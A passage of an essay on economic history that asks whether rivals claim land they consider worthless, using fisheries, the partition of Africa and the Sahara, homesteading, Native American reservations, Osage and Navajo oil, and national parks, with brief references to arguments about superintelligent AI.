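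A state that controlled a fishery could cut back its own fishing without leaving the fish to a rival. The United States and Norway let overfished stocks rebuild and then fished them again, according to Save Our Seas Magazine. In December 2006, Congress passed a law requiring an end to overfishing of all federally managed species by 2010, with yearly catch limits based on scientific advice (Murawski 2007). Atlantic bluefin tuna, which cross many borders, also appear to be recovering under international management, even though they crowd together, which keeps them cheap to catch.

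FAO's regional figures fit this explanation. Sharon Atieno of Science Africa, summarizing FAO's 2025 review, reports that more than 85% of stocks are sustainably fished off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada and around Australia and New Zealand, while more than half are overfished off northwest Africa. Northwest African countries have the same legal rights over their waters, but many have sold access to foreign fleets, and patrolling a large zone is expensive. Rich states can fail too. The northern cod stock collapsed 15 years after Canada took control of it.

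The zones also moved some of the fishing pressure elsewhere. Japan and the Soviet Union began to pull their fleets back in the 1970s, but other countries bought access to foreign waters or sent their boats further out. *Marine foods sourced from farther* attributes part of the growing distance between fishing grounds and consumers to these controls.

### Water that nobody fishes

Some of the ocean remains unfished, though estimates of how much vary widely. Tickler and colleagues estimate that more than 90% is fished, which is probably too high because they assume that a fleet catches a species wherever its range overlaps the fleet's area of operation. Estimates from satellite tracking are up to 73% for the whole ocean, which is probably too low because some boats switch off their transmitters. On the high seas alone, Sala and colleagues found fishing in 57% of the area when they used half-degree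 squares. The figure fell to 48% with squares half as wide, because less of the empty water around each boat was counted as fished.

Most of the untouched water is unproductive, icy or far from any port. Fishing boats on the high seas work mainly between 45 degrees north and 35 degrees south. Governments have agreed to keep commercial fishing out of the central Arctic Ocean for now, but elsewhere boats usually stay away because fishing would be unprofitable. These places are therefore mostly residual reserves. They protect coral on unfished seamounts for as long as boats stay away, but they protect tuna less well because tuna can swim into fished water.

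Even so, roughly half of the high seas had no detectable fishing in 2016, after decades of subsidies and with several rival fleets able to get there. This counts against the prediction that competitors will take worthless places as well as valuable ones. The rule of capture may be the reason. A fleet that visits a barren stretch of sea gains nothing, because it gets no title to the water and can't keep the next fleet out. Rivals for land can gain title, so they have more reason to claim a poor place early.

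## Whether rivals claimed African land they thought worthless

Between about 1880 and 1914, European governments claimed nearly all of Africa, including the Sahara. They treated most of the continent as open to whichever of them claimed it first, although the people who lived there had their own rulers, laws and pastures. The partition is therefore a test of whether rivals take places that would not repay the cost.

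European powers left land they thought worthless alone for most of the nineteenth century. According to *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024), traders, missionaries and colonial agents often asked for money to expand inland from Europe's coastal trading posts. Officials at home refused because they did not want to pay for running large territories of uncertain value. The refusals stopped in the early 1880s, when the major powers began to fear that others would shut them out. By 1887 Europeans had claimed 56% of the land within 300 kilometres of the coast, but only 22% of the land further inland. By 1895 the figures were 83% and 58%, and by 1902 Europeans had claimed 90% of the interior.

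### What a government had to do to claim land

Paine and colleagues show that the Berlin Conference, which met from November 1884 to February 1885, settled few borders, though many people believe that European governments divided Africa there. Half of Africa's colonial borders did not exist in any form until 1891 or later. No African government took part in the conference, not even that of Zanzibar, which the main European powers recognised as fully sovereign.

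The conference did produce two rules about claiming land, both in the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* ("World and Japan" Database). Article 34 required a power that took land on the African coast, or set up a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could object. (In a protectorate, a local ruler usually kept control of internal affairs but handed foreign relations to a European government.) Article 35 required powers to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and freedom of trade.

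Neither rule applied to the interior, and Europeans had already claimed most of the coast. Craven (2015), in *Between law and history*, adds that a protectorate required only the notice, a distinction British diplomats had promoted. He quotes the historian Sybil Crowe, who thought the rules were little more than a promise to announce an acquisition after making it. Germany, which had few colonies, had wanted title to depend on real control. But Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that powers later claimed interior land without showing that they occupied it.

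Craven thinks the conference still encouraged the partition, because governments extended their claims beforehand to strengthen their bargaining positions. Germany proclaimed protectorates over Togoland and Cameroon in July 1884. While the delegates met, the explorer Joseph Thomson was collecting treaties for a British company in what is now northern Nigeria.

Governments claimed inland territory under the doctrine of hinterland. *Colonial Jurisdiction*, an old newspaper item, defines this as the principle that whoever held a coast was entitled to as much of the country behind it as depended on it geographically, economically or politically. A government could make such a claim without sending anyone to the land, and the claim had no obvious limit. In May 1890 a speaker in the French Chamber of Deputies imagined a line from the edge of Tunisia through Lake Chad to the Congo, and said that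 most of the land between it and the sea was French or destined to come under French influence.

### The Anglo-French agreement of 1890

Britain recognised France's claim to much of the Sahara as part of a bargain about islands off East Africa. In June 1890 Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, agreed with Germany that Britain would have a protectorate over Zanzibar. France, which had joined Britain in guaranteeing Zanzibar's independence in 1862, protested. *French African Policy and the Anglo-French Agreement of 5 August 1890* (1969) describes the settlement, in which France accepted the British protectorate and Britain accepted a French one over Madagascar. Britain also recognised a French sphere of influence running south from France's Mediterranean possessions to a line between Say, on the River Niger, and Barruwa, on Lake Chad. A sphere of influence was an area that one power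 promised to leave to another, and the promise did not bind other powers.

The negotiators argued about the southern edge, where the desert gives way to farmland. The line had to bend north to leave the Royal Niger Company, a British chartered company, everything that "fairly belongs" to the kingdom of Sokoto. France asked to move the eastern end of the line further south, and Salisbury refused. Early in the talks, Alexandre Ribot, the French foreign minister, had said, laughing, that he hoped for something substantial and not just for show. He had also wanted changes to Britain's commercial treaty with Tunisia but did not get them.

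On 11 August Salisbury explained the agreement to the House of Lords. He said that land should be judged by its value as well as its extent, though anyone who only measured the map might think France had gained a great deal. He said farmers would call the Sahara "very light" land. Neither government had explored it, and he suspected that generations might pass before French or British civilisation reached it. In Paris the newspaper *L'Intransigeant* joked that France would harvest only sand and sunstroke there.

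Neither source was neutral, since Salisbury was defending the agreement against people who thought it too generous to France, and the newspaper was attacking the French government. *French Policy and the Origins of the Scramble for West Africa* (Newbury and Kanya-Forstner, 1969) describes some French officials' interest, from 1879, in a railway across the desert. It would have joined Algeria to the western Sudan, the savanna south of the Sahara, where one deputy estimated trade at 300 million francs a year. The government dropped the plan in 1881, after Tuareg fighters killed most of a survey party. But the Sahara still lay between French colonies to its north and south, so France could value it as a link even if it expected nothing from the land itself.

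Five days after Salisbury's speech, the London weekly the Spectator replied in *The Delimitation of Africa* that the desert's worthlessness "is, after all, hypothesis" and that the land might contain something of immense value. The magazine also welcomed the division of Africa because it thought nothing was more likely to cause quarrels than unallotted territory. On this view, even a government that expected nothing from a desert had a reason to settle who owned it.

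### When a poor place is worth claiming

These motives fit a simple rule. A government gains by taking a place if

V + D > C,

where V is the place's own value to the government, D is its denial value (the gain from keeping a rival out), and C is the cost of taking it. The value V includes anything the place might yield later.

Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will find minerals worth 500 in a desert 66 years from now. At 5% interest, money due in 66 years is worth about a twenty-fifth as much today, so the chance is worth 500 × 0.1 ÷ 25 = 2. Keeping a rival's forts away from a nearby colony is worth another 3. Drawing a line on a map costs 1 in diplomats' time and small concessions. Settling the desert would bring in 4 from trade and taxes but cost 40 for wells, roads and soldiers.

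| Choice | Own value | Denial value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper claim, with a rival nearby | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Settlement, with a rival nearby | 6 | 3 | 40 | −31 |
| Paper claim, with no rival | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the minerals add nothing to the value of a claim because a government without rivals could wait to claim the land until someone found them. Rivalry therefore creates both reasons for claiming the desert. This may be why officials who had refused to expand inland for decades changed their minds within a few years.

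The example also shows why the weakness of the Berlin rules mattered. A strict version of the German position would have required a government to settle a desert to own it. The government would then lose 31 by claiming the desert, so it would leave it alone. Because a line on a map was enough, even tiny values could justify a claim. Settlers who race for farmland may also claim it before it is profitable, but they usually have to live on it or work it, which costs them more than a treaty costs a government.

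The prediction that rivals take worthless places is therefore right about claims in the Sahara, although Europeans generally took better land first. Paine and colleagues note that the agreements of 1889–94 divided most of the interior except the Sahara, so they don't treat the 1890 promise as settling who owned the desert. They also find that straight lines form the main part of 37% of Africa's colonial borders, and that these borders are mostly in deserts. Diplomats took more care over rivers, lakes and the frontiers of African states.

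### What happened to the desert

The 1890 agreement at first changed nothing for the Tuareg and other Saharan peoples. French troops took the oasis of In Salah around the turn of the century and defeated the Tuareg of the Ahaggar mountains in 1902. Even then, herders kept using most of the pastures. The African Economic History Network's *African Borders* reports that some straight borders in the Sahara follow the homelands of different Tuareg groups, so not all the lines across the desert were arbitrary.

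The desert became valuable in 1956, 66 years after the agreement, when prospectors found large amounts of oil and gas in the Algerian part. Algerians were already fighting for independence, and France tried to keep the Sahara out of any settlement. It gave up that demand in 1961, and the desert became part of independent Algeria the following year. France's early claim had secured the oil against Britain, and French companies continued to produce it after independence, but Algeria took majority control of their operations in 1971.

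Uranium brought a more lasting return. French geologists found it in northern Niger, well north of the line from Say to Barruwa, and mining began at Arlit in 1971, 11 years after Niger became independent. A French company had lost control of operations at the main mine by the end of 2024, but it still owned most of the mine when Niger's military government announced in June 2025 that it would nationalise it.

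The desert's low value also attracted its most destructive use. France carried out 17 nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara between 1960 and 1966, at sites it chose because few people lived nearby. Four were in the open air near Reggane and 13 were underground at In Ekker. Eleven took place after independence, under the terms of the peace agreement. In May 1962 an underground explosion at In Ekker broke through to the surface and released a radioactive cloud that exposed soldiers, workers and local people.

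By 1900 France had claimed almost all of its share of the Sahara and used almost none of it. Most of the Sahara never had a mine, an oil well or a test site. But the claim determined who could later decide to drill, mine or explode bombs there, and the people living in the desert had no part in making it.

### Strategic and commercial motives

Historians disagree about how much profit drove the partition. In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued that African markets were too small to explain why Britain joined in. They thought Britain was mainly protecting its routes to Asia. It occupied Egypt in 1882, after political upheaval there threatened its interests in the Suez Canal, and then wanted the upper Nile to protect Egypt. In 1898, British and French troops nearly fought over the upper Nile at Fashoda, a remote post in marshy country with little trade.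 In terms of the rule, Robinson and Gallagher put most weight on denial value.

Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018), in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble?*, make a stronger case for trade. Using prices and quantities of African exports, they found that the prices of most West African crops rose relative to the price of imports from 1835 until the mid-1880s. Between 1853 and 1885, rising relative prices accounted for a third of the growth in the value of exports to Britain and 55% of the growth in exports to France. Earlier historians, who relied mainly on British trade in palm oil, had thought these markets were declining before the partition. But France bought gum and groundnuts, whose prices held up.

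Trade with Africa was a tiny part of Britain's imperial trade, but West Africa had a significant and growing share of France's, which could explain why France led the push into the West African interior. Frankema and colleagues do not claim that trade explains everything, since conquest was also becoming cheaper as steamships and telegraphs spread, quinine made malaria less deadly and machine guns gave small European forces a great advantage. The boom did not continue, and in their figures relative prices fell from around 1885 until 1939.

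The dates also conflict with a purely strategic account of West Africa. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner place the change in French policy in 1879–80, before Britain occupied Egypt, so it cannot have begun as retaliation. They attribute it chiefly to two ministers, Charles de Freycinet and Jean Jauréguiberry, who were willing to spend public money on territory. Pressure from merchants does not fully explain the decision.

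Better prices raised V, fear of rivals raised D, and medicine and machine guns lowered C, all within a few decades, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the partition as a whole. France's claim to the desert is easier to explain. Groundnuts and palm oil do not grow there, so the export boom gave France little reason to want the land itself. France claimed it because it lay between more promising places, because someone else might have claimed it, and because the claim cost almost nothing.

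### Which countries escaped

If poverty protected land from rivals, the poorest countries should have been the most likely to stay independent. In *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein studied 111 non-European countries, 92 of which western European powers colonised. They measured each country's development before Europeans arrived in three ways: how long its people had farmed, how long it had had states, and which technologies, such as writing, ploughs and firearms, its people used in 1500. They also included latitude, malaria, and distance from Europe by sea and by land.

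Countries with older states, older farming or more technology were less likely to become colonies, and those that did usually became colonies later. Distance also protected countries, with a kilometre overland counting for roughly 11 to 16 times as much as a kilometre by sea, close to some estimates of the difference in transport costs before railways. Malaria delayed colonisation but did not reliably prevent it. Together, these factors accounted for a little over half the variation in which countries Europeans colonised, and the three measures of early development alone accounted for about a quarter. In the published version, *Who was colonized and when?*, Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016) report that the effect of early development held up better than the others when they changed the sample.

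These results suggest that the difficulty of conquest mattered a great deal. China, Japan and Turkey were valuable, but their armies and governments were hard to overcome. The study is a weaker test of whether low value protected anyone, because it doesn't directly measure what a country's land was worth to an invader. It also treats each country as a unit, so it can't show whether Europeans took a country's farmland and left its deserts. It counts a country as "never colonised" if no western European power ruled there, but nine of the 19 countries in that group came under Russian or Japanese rule.

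In Africa, only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent in 1914. Ethiopia fits the study's main finding, since it was an old state with a long history of farming. Italy invaded, but in 1896 the emperor Menelik II defeated its army at Adwa with a large force that had many modern rifles. Menelik was also conquering neighbouring peoples to the south in these years, so Ethiopia escaped colonisation partly by joining the race for land. Italy invaded again in 1935 and occupied the country from 1936 to 1941. Ertan and colleagues therefore count Ethiopia as colonised, but their results change little if they don't.

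Liberia was a young and weak state. Free Black Americans began settling there in the 1820s and declared independence in 1847. Britain and France both took land that Liberia claimed, but neither took the whole country, probably because of its ties to the United States and because each would have objected if the other had. The settlers' government ruled the indigenous peoples of the interior without giving them equal rights, so Liberia's independence meant less to them.

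Britain, France and Italy all claimed parts of the arid Somali coast, even though it was much poorer than the Ethiopian highlands behind it. The coast was easy to reach by ship and lay beside the sea route to India, while an army defended the highlands.

### Places left between rivals

The earlier example assumed that nobody would fight over the claim. Suppose instead that claiming the desert carries a one-in-ten risk of a war that would cost 100. The expected cost of the claim rises from 1 to 11, which is more than the 5 the desert is worth, so the government should leave it alone. Fear of war can also keep rivals from claiming a much richer place if they could do each other serious damage.

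In Siam, now Thailand, for example, Britain and France took the poorer edges of the country but left the rich centre. Siam lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1893 France sent gunboats to Bangkok and forced Siam to give up its territory east of the River Mekong. Britain and France then agreed in 1896 that neither would send troops into the central valley of the Chao Phraya without the other's consent. The valley produced most of Siam's rice for export and contained its capital. Over the next 13 years, Siam gave up more of its outlying territory to both powers but kept the valley.

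Siam's survival is close to a counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, which seems to rule out rivals sparing a valuable place without caring about the people who live there. Britain and France each feared a conflict with the other more than they wanted the valley. But Siam also helped to save itself, because King Chulalongkorn reformed its government and gave up land to avoid wars he would have lost. British merchants already handled much of Siam's trade, so Britain would have gained less by ruling the country than the value of its rice suggests.

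Afghanistan separated the Russian Empire from British India. Britain invaded it in 1839 and 1878, and found it far easier to enter than to hold. After the second war, Britain controlled Afghanistan's foreign relations until 1919 but left its rulers in charge at home. In 1895 Britain and Russia arranged for Afghanistan to hold the Wakhan corridor, a thinly populated strip of high mountain land, so that their empires would not touch. Either empire could have claimed the strip, but each was satisfied with keeping the other out.

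The Wakhan was as unpromising as the Sahara, but the rivals kept it as a gap between them instead of dividing it. In West Africa, rivals had divided the land because they expected quarrels over any area without an agreed owner. In Central Asia, they thought a shared border was more dangerous, because it would have brought Russian troops to the edge of Britain's most valuable possession. They could keep the gap only because someone else was available to govern it. A strong interest in keeping each other out can therefore lead rivals to leave a place alone, provided they trust a third party to exclude them both.

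Sometimes rivals leave a gap between their territories without agreeing to do so. In 1804–06 Meriwether Lewis and William Clark crossed North America from the Mississippi valley to the Pacific. They saw huge numbers of bison, elk and deer along the upper Missouri, but so few large animals west of the Rocky Mountains that they bought dogs to eat. Paul Martin and Christine Szuter, in *War Zones and Game Sinks in Lewis and Clark's West* (1999), attribute much of the difference to people. The richest hunting grounds lay between peoples at war, where hunters risked being killed. West of the mountains, more people hunted in greater safety and had thinned the game. Clark himself wrote in 1806 that wild animals were most numerous in the country between warring nations.

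War was probably not the only cause, since the plains also grow much more grass for bison than the dry country along the Columbia River. But Clark's observation is good evidence that danger can protect something valuable even when nobody intends to preserve it. The animals were worth hunting and within the hunters' reach. The protection lasted only while the hunters had reason to fear one another. By the early 1880s the US Army had forced the peoples of the northern plains onto reservations, and commercial hunters killed nearly all the bison there within a few years.

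## Whether poor land stayed with those it was left to

The US government often put reservations for Native Americans on land that settlers did not want. This makes reservations a harder test of Yudkowsky's view than the conquest of the Americas as a whole, because at first nobody had much reason to take them. Some reservation land later turned out to contain gold, oil or uranium, and other land that farmers had passed over became national parks. The later history of these places shows whether only their low value had protected them.

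### The race for free land

Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim up to 160 acres (65 hectares) of federal land and own it after living on and farming it for five years. People who did not want to wait could usually buy land for $1.25 an acre. Allen and Leonard (2024) report in *Late Homesteading* that homesteaders acquired 270 million acres, about a seventh of the land in the 48 contiguous states.

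The two prices sorted the land by quality. If a plot was likely to lose money for anyone who took it, nobody claimed it and the government kept it. If it was worth something, but less than $1.25 an acre, only homesteaders wanted it. Homesteaders and buyers both raced for plots worth more than that.

The most famous race began at noon on 22 April 1889 in what is now Oklahoma, when soldiers let settlers into nearly two million acres that the Creek and Seminole nations had given up after the Civil War. Popular accounts put the crowd at 50,000, but *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings* (2020) concludes that historical accounts of these openings greatly overstate the numbers. *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) studied more than 73,000 homestead claims from five such rushes and one lottery. Settlers raced faster where the land was better or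 racing was easier, so they hurried least for the poorest plots.

In Oklahoma everyone was supposed to start at the same hour, so people competed by riding fast. Most of the frontier had no starting time, so settlers there could compete by arriving years earlier.

### How early claimants arrive

Like Southey, Anderson and Hill (1990) argued in *The Race for Property Rights* that free land draws settlers before farming is profitable. In the earlier example, settlers came 20 years before a secure owner would have. Under the general formula, this gap depends only on the interest rate.

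Suppose a farm would earn R this year, which may be a loss, and that its income rises by g every year as railways and towns come closer. The interest rate is r, and a claimant has to work the land from the start. An income of R every year forever is worth R/r today. Each yearly rise also lasts forever, so it is worth g/r when it comes. Because a new rise comes every year, all of them together are worth g/r². The whole claim is therefore worth

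R/r + g/r².

A secure owner would wait until R reached zero, but racing settlers come as soon as the claim is worth anything at all. That happens when

R/r + g/r² = 0, or R = −g/r.

Settlers arrive when annual income from farming is −g/r, where r is the interest rate. Income rises by g a year, so it takes 1/r years to reach zero. At 5% interest, settlers arrive 20 years before farming breaks even.

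Land attracts settlers 20 years before it breaks even, whether its prospects are modest or excellent, because the 20 years does not depend on g. Poor quality therefore protects a plot only by delaying the date when farming it becomes profitable. The exception is land that loses money now and whose income nobody expects to rise, which stays unclaimed.

Settlers come 10 years early at an interest rate of 10% and 50 years early at 2%, because patient people give more weight to distant profits. Patience has the opposite effect in Thompson's model of a superintelligence that wants zinc, where it makes the AI more restrained because the AI wants people to go on producing.

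Lueck and Miceli make different assumptions and reach a similar result. In their model, income is positive from the start and grows by a fixed percentage, but a claimant must pay a one-time cost. If the cost is 100, interest is 5% and income grows by 2% a year, a secure owner would wait to pay it until the land earned 5 a year. Racing settlers would claim the land when it earned 3, about 25 years sooner, and the race would use up the land's entire value.

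This waste depends on the settlers being alike. Suppose one of them can establish a claim for only 60. He needs to arrive just before the others, when the land earns 3 a year, which is when an owner with his costs would have chosen to start. Nothing is wasted, and he gains 40. Economists disagree about which situation was more common on the frontier. Lueck and Miceli cite Anderson and Hill's study as evidence that homesteading caused wasteful races, and a 1991 study by Douglas Allen as evidence that it wasted little.

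Settlers gave up roughly half of all homestead claims without gaining title. Many may have come too early, but drought, debt and speculation could also explain why they gave up.

### Land that homesteaders took late, or never

Homesteading continued after the good land ran out. Allen and Leonard counted 1.27 million homesteads in 16 western states, and 63% of them dated from after 1895. Congress encouraged settlers to try drier land by doubling the plot size to 320 acres in 1909, and it allowed 640 acres for ranches in 1916. Like the poor grounds in the fishery model, this land had been left alone only until conditions changed.

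Allen and Leonard think the government also had a legal motive. By the late nineteenth century it had taken large areas from tribes without valid treaties, and it feared that courts might order it to return them. Once settlers had built farms there, a tribe that won its case could expect money but not the land. Settlers therefore gave the government denial value, in the sense used for the Sahara, even on plots worth little as farms.

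To test this idea, they used an 1899 government compilation of land cessions. They classed a cession as "taken" if, for example, the government had acted alone, had paid nothing or had never ratified the treaty. They then compared plots, controlling for soil, terrain, railways and other differences. Plots on taken land were 18.5 percentage points more likely to be late homesteads than plots that tribes had ceded more or less willingly. Among plots that passed into private hands after 1895, homesteading was 8.4 percentage points more common on taken land, compared with a baseline of 78%. In Montana, 84% of the land that officials opened to the larger 320-acre homesteads was taken land.

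These results show where late homesteaders went, but the government's motive is harder to establish. Politicians also wanted to please western voters, and doubts about title may have lowered the price of taken land until it was not worth selling, so that it went to homesteaders without the government planning it. Allen and Leonard accept the point about price and include it in their explanation. They argue that Congress could have ended homesteading but instead revised the law repeatedly, always keeping the requirement to live on the land. In *Why the Rush*, they extend the argument to military threats against American control of the West.

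Even so, settlers left a great deal of land unclaimed. The federal government still manages more than 640 million acres, nearly 30% of the country, much of it desert, mountain or Alaskan wilderness. Ranchers grazed cattle on large parts of the dry West for decades without owning them. In 1934 Congress began to regulate this grazing, and the government soon closed most of the remaining land to homesteaders.

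A large residual reserve survived homesteading, which counts against the prediction that competitors take worthless places as readily as good ones. A homestead required years of residence, unlike France's claim to the Sahara, which existed only on paper.

### Gold in the Black Hills

The Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, changed hands much faster. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that recognised the hills as part of a large Sioux reservation. Settlers thought the surrounding plains too dry to farm. The Lakota, the western Sioux, had also just fought the army and made it abandon a line of forts, so both their strength and the land's poverty had protected it.

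In 1874 an army expedition led by George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills. Miners poured in, and the army soon stopped trying to keep them out. The government offered to buy the hills for $6 million, but the Lakota refused. War followed in 1876. The Lakota and their allies killed Custer and more than 200 of his men at the Little Bighorn, but they could not hold out through the winter, and Congress cut off food supplies to the reservation until the Sioux gave up the hills. Under the treaty, three-quarters of the adult men had to agree to any sale. Only about a tenth signed, but Congress took the land in February 1877. Allen and Leonard report that the Sioux, who had held rights over 134 million acres, were left with 15 million. One mine in the hills produced about 40 million ounces of gold before it closed in 2002.

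The treaty had some effect a century later, when the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux about $106 million in compensation, including interest. The Sioux nations refused the money because they wanted the land, and the unclaimed sum has since grown to more than a billion dollars. By 1980 the hills contained towns, mines, farms and Mount Rushmore, and the court could offer the Sioux money but not the land. Allen and Leonard think the government wanted settlement elsewhere to have the same result.

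Gold explains when the seizure happened, but not why it succeeded. Railways were bringing soldiers and settlers west, and hunters were killing the bison that the Lakota lived on. Tribes without gold also lost most of their land in the same period. Because the Lakota's land became more valuable just as they became less able to defend it, nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the loss.

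### Allotment and the middling land

In 1887 Congress passed the Dawes Act, which let the government divide a reservation into private farms. Agents assigned each family a plot, often 160 acres, then declared the rest "surplus" and opened it to settlers. The government held the families' plots in trust, so the owners could not sell for 25 years unless an official judged them competent sooner. Many reformers believed private farms would help Native Americans prosper, while settlers and their representatives wanted the surplus land.

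Tribal land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Roughly 60 million of the 90 million acres lost were surplus land, and families lost most of the rest through sales, unpaid taxes or debts after they received full title.

Tribes that went to court got little help. In the early 1890s the Kiowa and their neighbours refused to agree to allotment. According to a history that Allen and Leonard quote, federal commissioners replaced the partly signed agreement with an altered version that contained forged signatures and was still at least 21 signatures short of the number required. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, with help from the Indian Rights Association, a group of white reformers. The government gave out the surplus land by lottery in 1901, while his case was still in the courts, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1903.

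Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2018) find in *Land Quality, Land Rights, and Indigenous Poverty* that the government promoted private title and outside settlement more aggressively where the land was good. Their *Poverty from Incomplete Property Rights* reports that the government was less likely to allot reservations with relatively poor land, so tribes kept control of it. Reservations with the best land were more likely to pass entirely into private ownership. On land of middling quality, the government assigned plots to individuals but often had not released them from trust by 1934, when Congress ended allotment and kept the remaining plots in trust.

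Trust land becomes harder to use as it passes to heirs. When the owner of a trust plot dies, the heirs usually inherit shares in the whole plot instead of separate pieces. If each owner leaves four heirs, a 160-acre farm has 64 owners after three generations, each with the equivalent of 2.5 acres. Someone who wants to lease the farm or borrow against it then needs the agreement of many relatives and a federal agency. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights Without Transfer Rights*, find that people farm and develop such land less than land with full title.

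This may explain an odd pattern in incomes. American counties with more prime farmland are richer. Among reservations, however, Leonard and colleagues found that income per person between 1970 and 2010 was lowest where the share of prime farmland was middling. When they accounted for divided ownership, more prime land went with higher income, as it does across counties. Reservations differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that allotment caused the dip, but the history gives good reason to think it contributed.

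Low value did protect land in this period. Tribes on the worst land were more likely to keep it together and under their own control, and some ended up better off than tribes whose land had been good enough to divide. But the period ended in 1934, before anyone knew what much of the worst land was worth.

### Oil under the Osage and the Navajo

The Osage deliberately chose poor land when they moved from Kansas to what is now Oklahoma in the early 1870s and bought about 1.5 million acres from the Cherokee. One of their leaders reportedly recommended the rocky hills because white farmers could not plough them and would leave the Osage in peace.

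Drillers found oil on the Osage reservation in 1897. Unlike the Lakota, the Osage had bought their land, and Congress had exempted them from the Dawes Act, so the government had to bargain with them. In 1906 they accepted allotment on unusual terms. They divided the whole surface among the tribe's 2,229 members, which left no surplus for settlers, and kept everything underground as common property. Each member received an equal share of the mineral income, known as a headright. Outsiders therefore could not acquire the oil field by buying farms from one family after another.

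In 1923 alone, the tribe earned more than $30 million. The tribe kept the oil, but Congress required Osage people whom officials considered incompetent to have guardians, usually local white men, and many guardians stole from them. Other outsiders married into Osage families and murdered relatives to inherit their headrights. At least two dozen Osage were killed this way or died in suspicious circumstances in the early 1920s. In 1925 Congress barred outsiders from inheriting headrights from people with at least half Osage ancestry. People and institutions outside the tribe still own about a quarter of the headrights, and Osage people no longer own most of the surface land. In 2011 the government agreed to pay the tribe $380 million for mismanaging tribal money.

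The Navajo had less legal protection at first. An 1868 treaty let them return to part of their homeland, a dry plateau in Arizona and New Mexico. Presidents later enlarged the reservation many times by executive order, partly because few settlers wanted the land. Oil companies arrived in the early 1920s. In 1922 the interior secretary, Albert Fall, ruled that land added by executive order was public land, which companies could lease without paying the tribe. Native Americans and white reformers protested, and the attorney general rejected Fall's ruling in 1924. In 1927 Congress gave tribes the royalties and barred presidents from changing the boundaries of such reservations on their own.

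The Navajo kept their reservation, now the largest in the United States, but owning the land did not protect it from contamination. From 1944 to 1986, companies dug about 30 million tons of uranium ore there, mostly for nuclear weapons, and abandoned more than 500 mines. Many Navajo miners died of lung cancer, and some families drank contaminated water for years. The government wanted the uranium but did not want the desert around it, so most of this harm was a side effect of mining.

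### How present reservations compare with earlier lands

Individual cases can mislead, because a few tribes found oil and most did not. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compares the earliest documented lands of most tribes in the contiguous United States with their present lands. It draws on treaties, court records, tribal archives and other sources. It records the earlier lands by county and the present lands by much smaller census areas.

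Tribes once had a documented presence in about 7 million square kilometres and now have a recognised presence in about 427,000, a fall of 94%. When Farrell and colleagues counted land once for each tribe that had used it, the fall was 99%. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land at all. The rest have on average 2.6% of their former area, and half of them have 0.4% or less. A tribe's old and new lands are on average 239 kilometres apart.

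These percentages depend partly on the method. A tribe that lived in one corner of a county counts as having used all of it, which overstates the earlier areas. But the present figures include parts of Oklahoma where tribes no longer own most of the land, and the historical records leave out some tribes. None of this would change the finding that tribes lost nearly all their land.

The new lands were not worse in every respect.

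| Feature | Present lands compared with earlier lands |
|---|---|
| Days a year above 100°F (38°C) | About 1.8 more |
| Yearly rain and snow | 23% less |
| Chance of lying above an oil and gas basin | 19% lower |
| Elevation | 21% lower |
| Ruggedness | 29% lower |
| Organic carbon in the soil | No clear difference |

Farrell and colleagues say that tribes' present lands may on average suit agriculture better than their old ones did, because lower and flatter land is usually easier to farm. They also warn that the present lands are hotter and drier, and that a tribe needs a reasonable amount of land to farm at all. The old territories included high mountains, which lowered their average suitability even when the valleys were excellent.

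Officials drew many reservations before anyone had drilled in the region, and some before there was an oil industry, so the oil result does not show that the government put tribes where it knew there was no oil. The difference must come partly from chance and partly from later losses, but the comparison covers only two dates, so it cannot separate the two. The difference also depends on whether Oklahoma is included. For producing wells, Farrell and colleagues found no significant difference overall, but outside Oklahoma the share of tribal land with oil wells was about half that of the earlier lands.

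The study is therefore strong evidence that rivals left tribes very little, but weaker evidence about what happened when a place left to a tribe became valuable. The dates in the Lakota, Osage and Navajo cases are more useful for that question.

### Whether national parks were worthless

In his 1979 book *National Parks: The American Experience*, the historian Alfred Runte argued that Americans protected scenery in much the same way. He wrote that Congress created parks only on land that seemed useless for lumber, mining, grazing or farming, and that parks "must appear worthless, and remain worthless, to survive". He took the word "worthless" from Senator John Conness of California, who asked Congress to protect Yosemite Valley in 1864 and told his colleagues that the land was "for all public purposes worthless".

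Glacier National Park, in Montana, fits this account closely. Its eastern half was part of the Blackfeet reservation until the 1890s. People wanted the land because prospectors expected to find copper in the mountains, and in 1895 the Blackfeet, who were short of food, agreed to sell it for $1.5 million. The miners found little, and in 1910 Congress made the area part of the park.

In *National Parks* (1983), an essay with the same main title as Runte's book, Richard Sellars objected that Runte had defined both parks and worth too narrowly. When Runte wrote, only about 13% of the sites that the National Park Service ran had the formal title of national park. The others included a building on Wall Street and 36 acres of central Philadelphia. Runte also gave little weight to tourism. The Northern Pacific Railway campaigned for Yellowstone, and the Great Northern for Glacier, because they expected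 to sell tickets and hotel rooms. Sellars thought that park supporters had called the land worthless to win votes, and that Runte had wrongly taken their claim as fact.

Runte answered that Congress had meant natural resources, which the national economy depended on. He argued that the country could do without skyscrapers in Central Park but not without timber, oil and water power. He pointed out that Americans who condemned souvenir sellers at Niagara Falls had welcomed power stations there.

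Both are partly right, and they disagree mostly about what counts as value. City sites show that Americans will keep expensive land for public use, but a historic building on Wall Street was never at risk from mining. The railways' interest in Yellowstone supports Sellars's claim that the land had value, but that value came from preserving the scenery. A better test is a park where someone later found a use that would destroy it.

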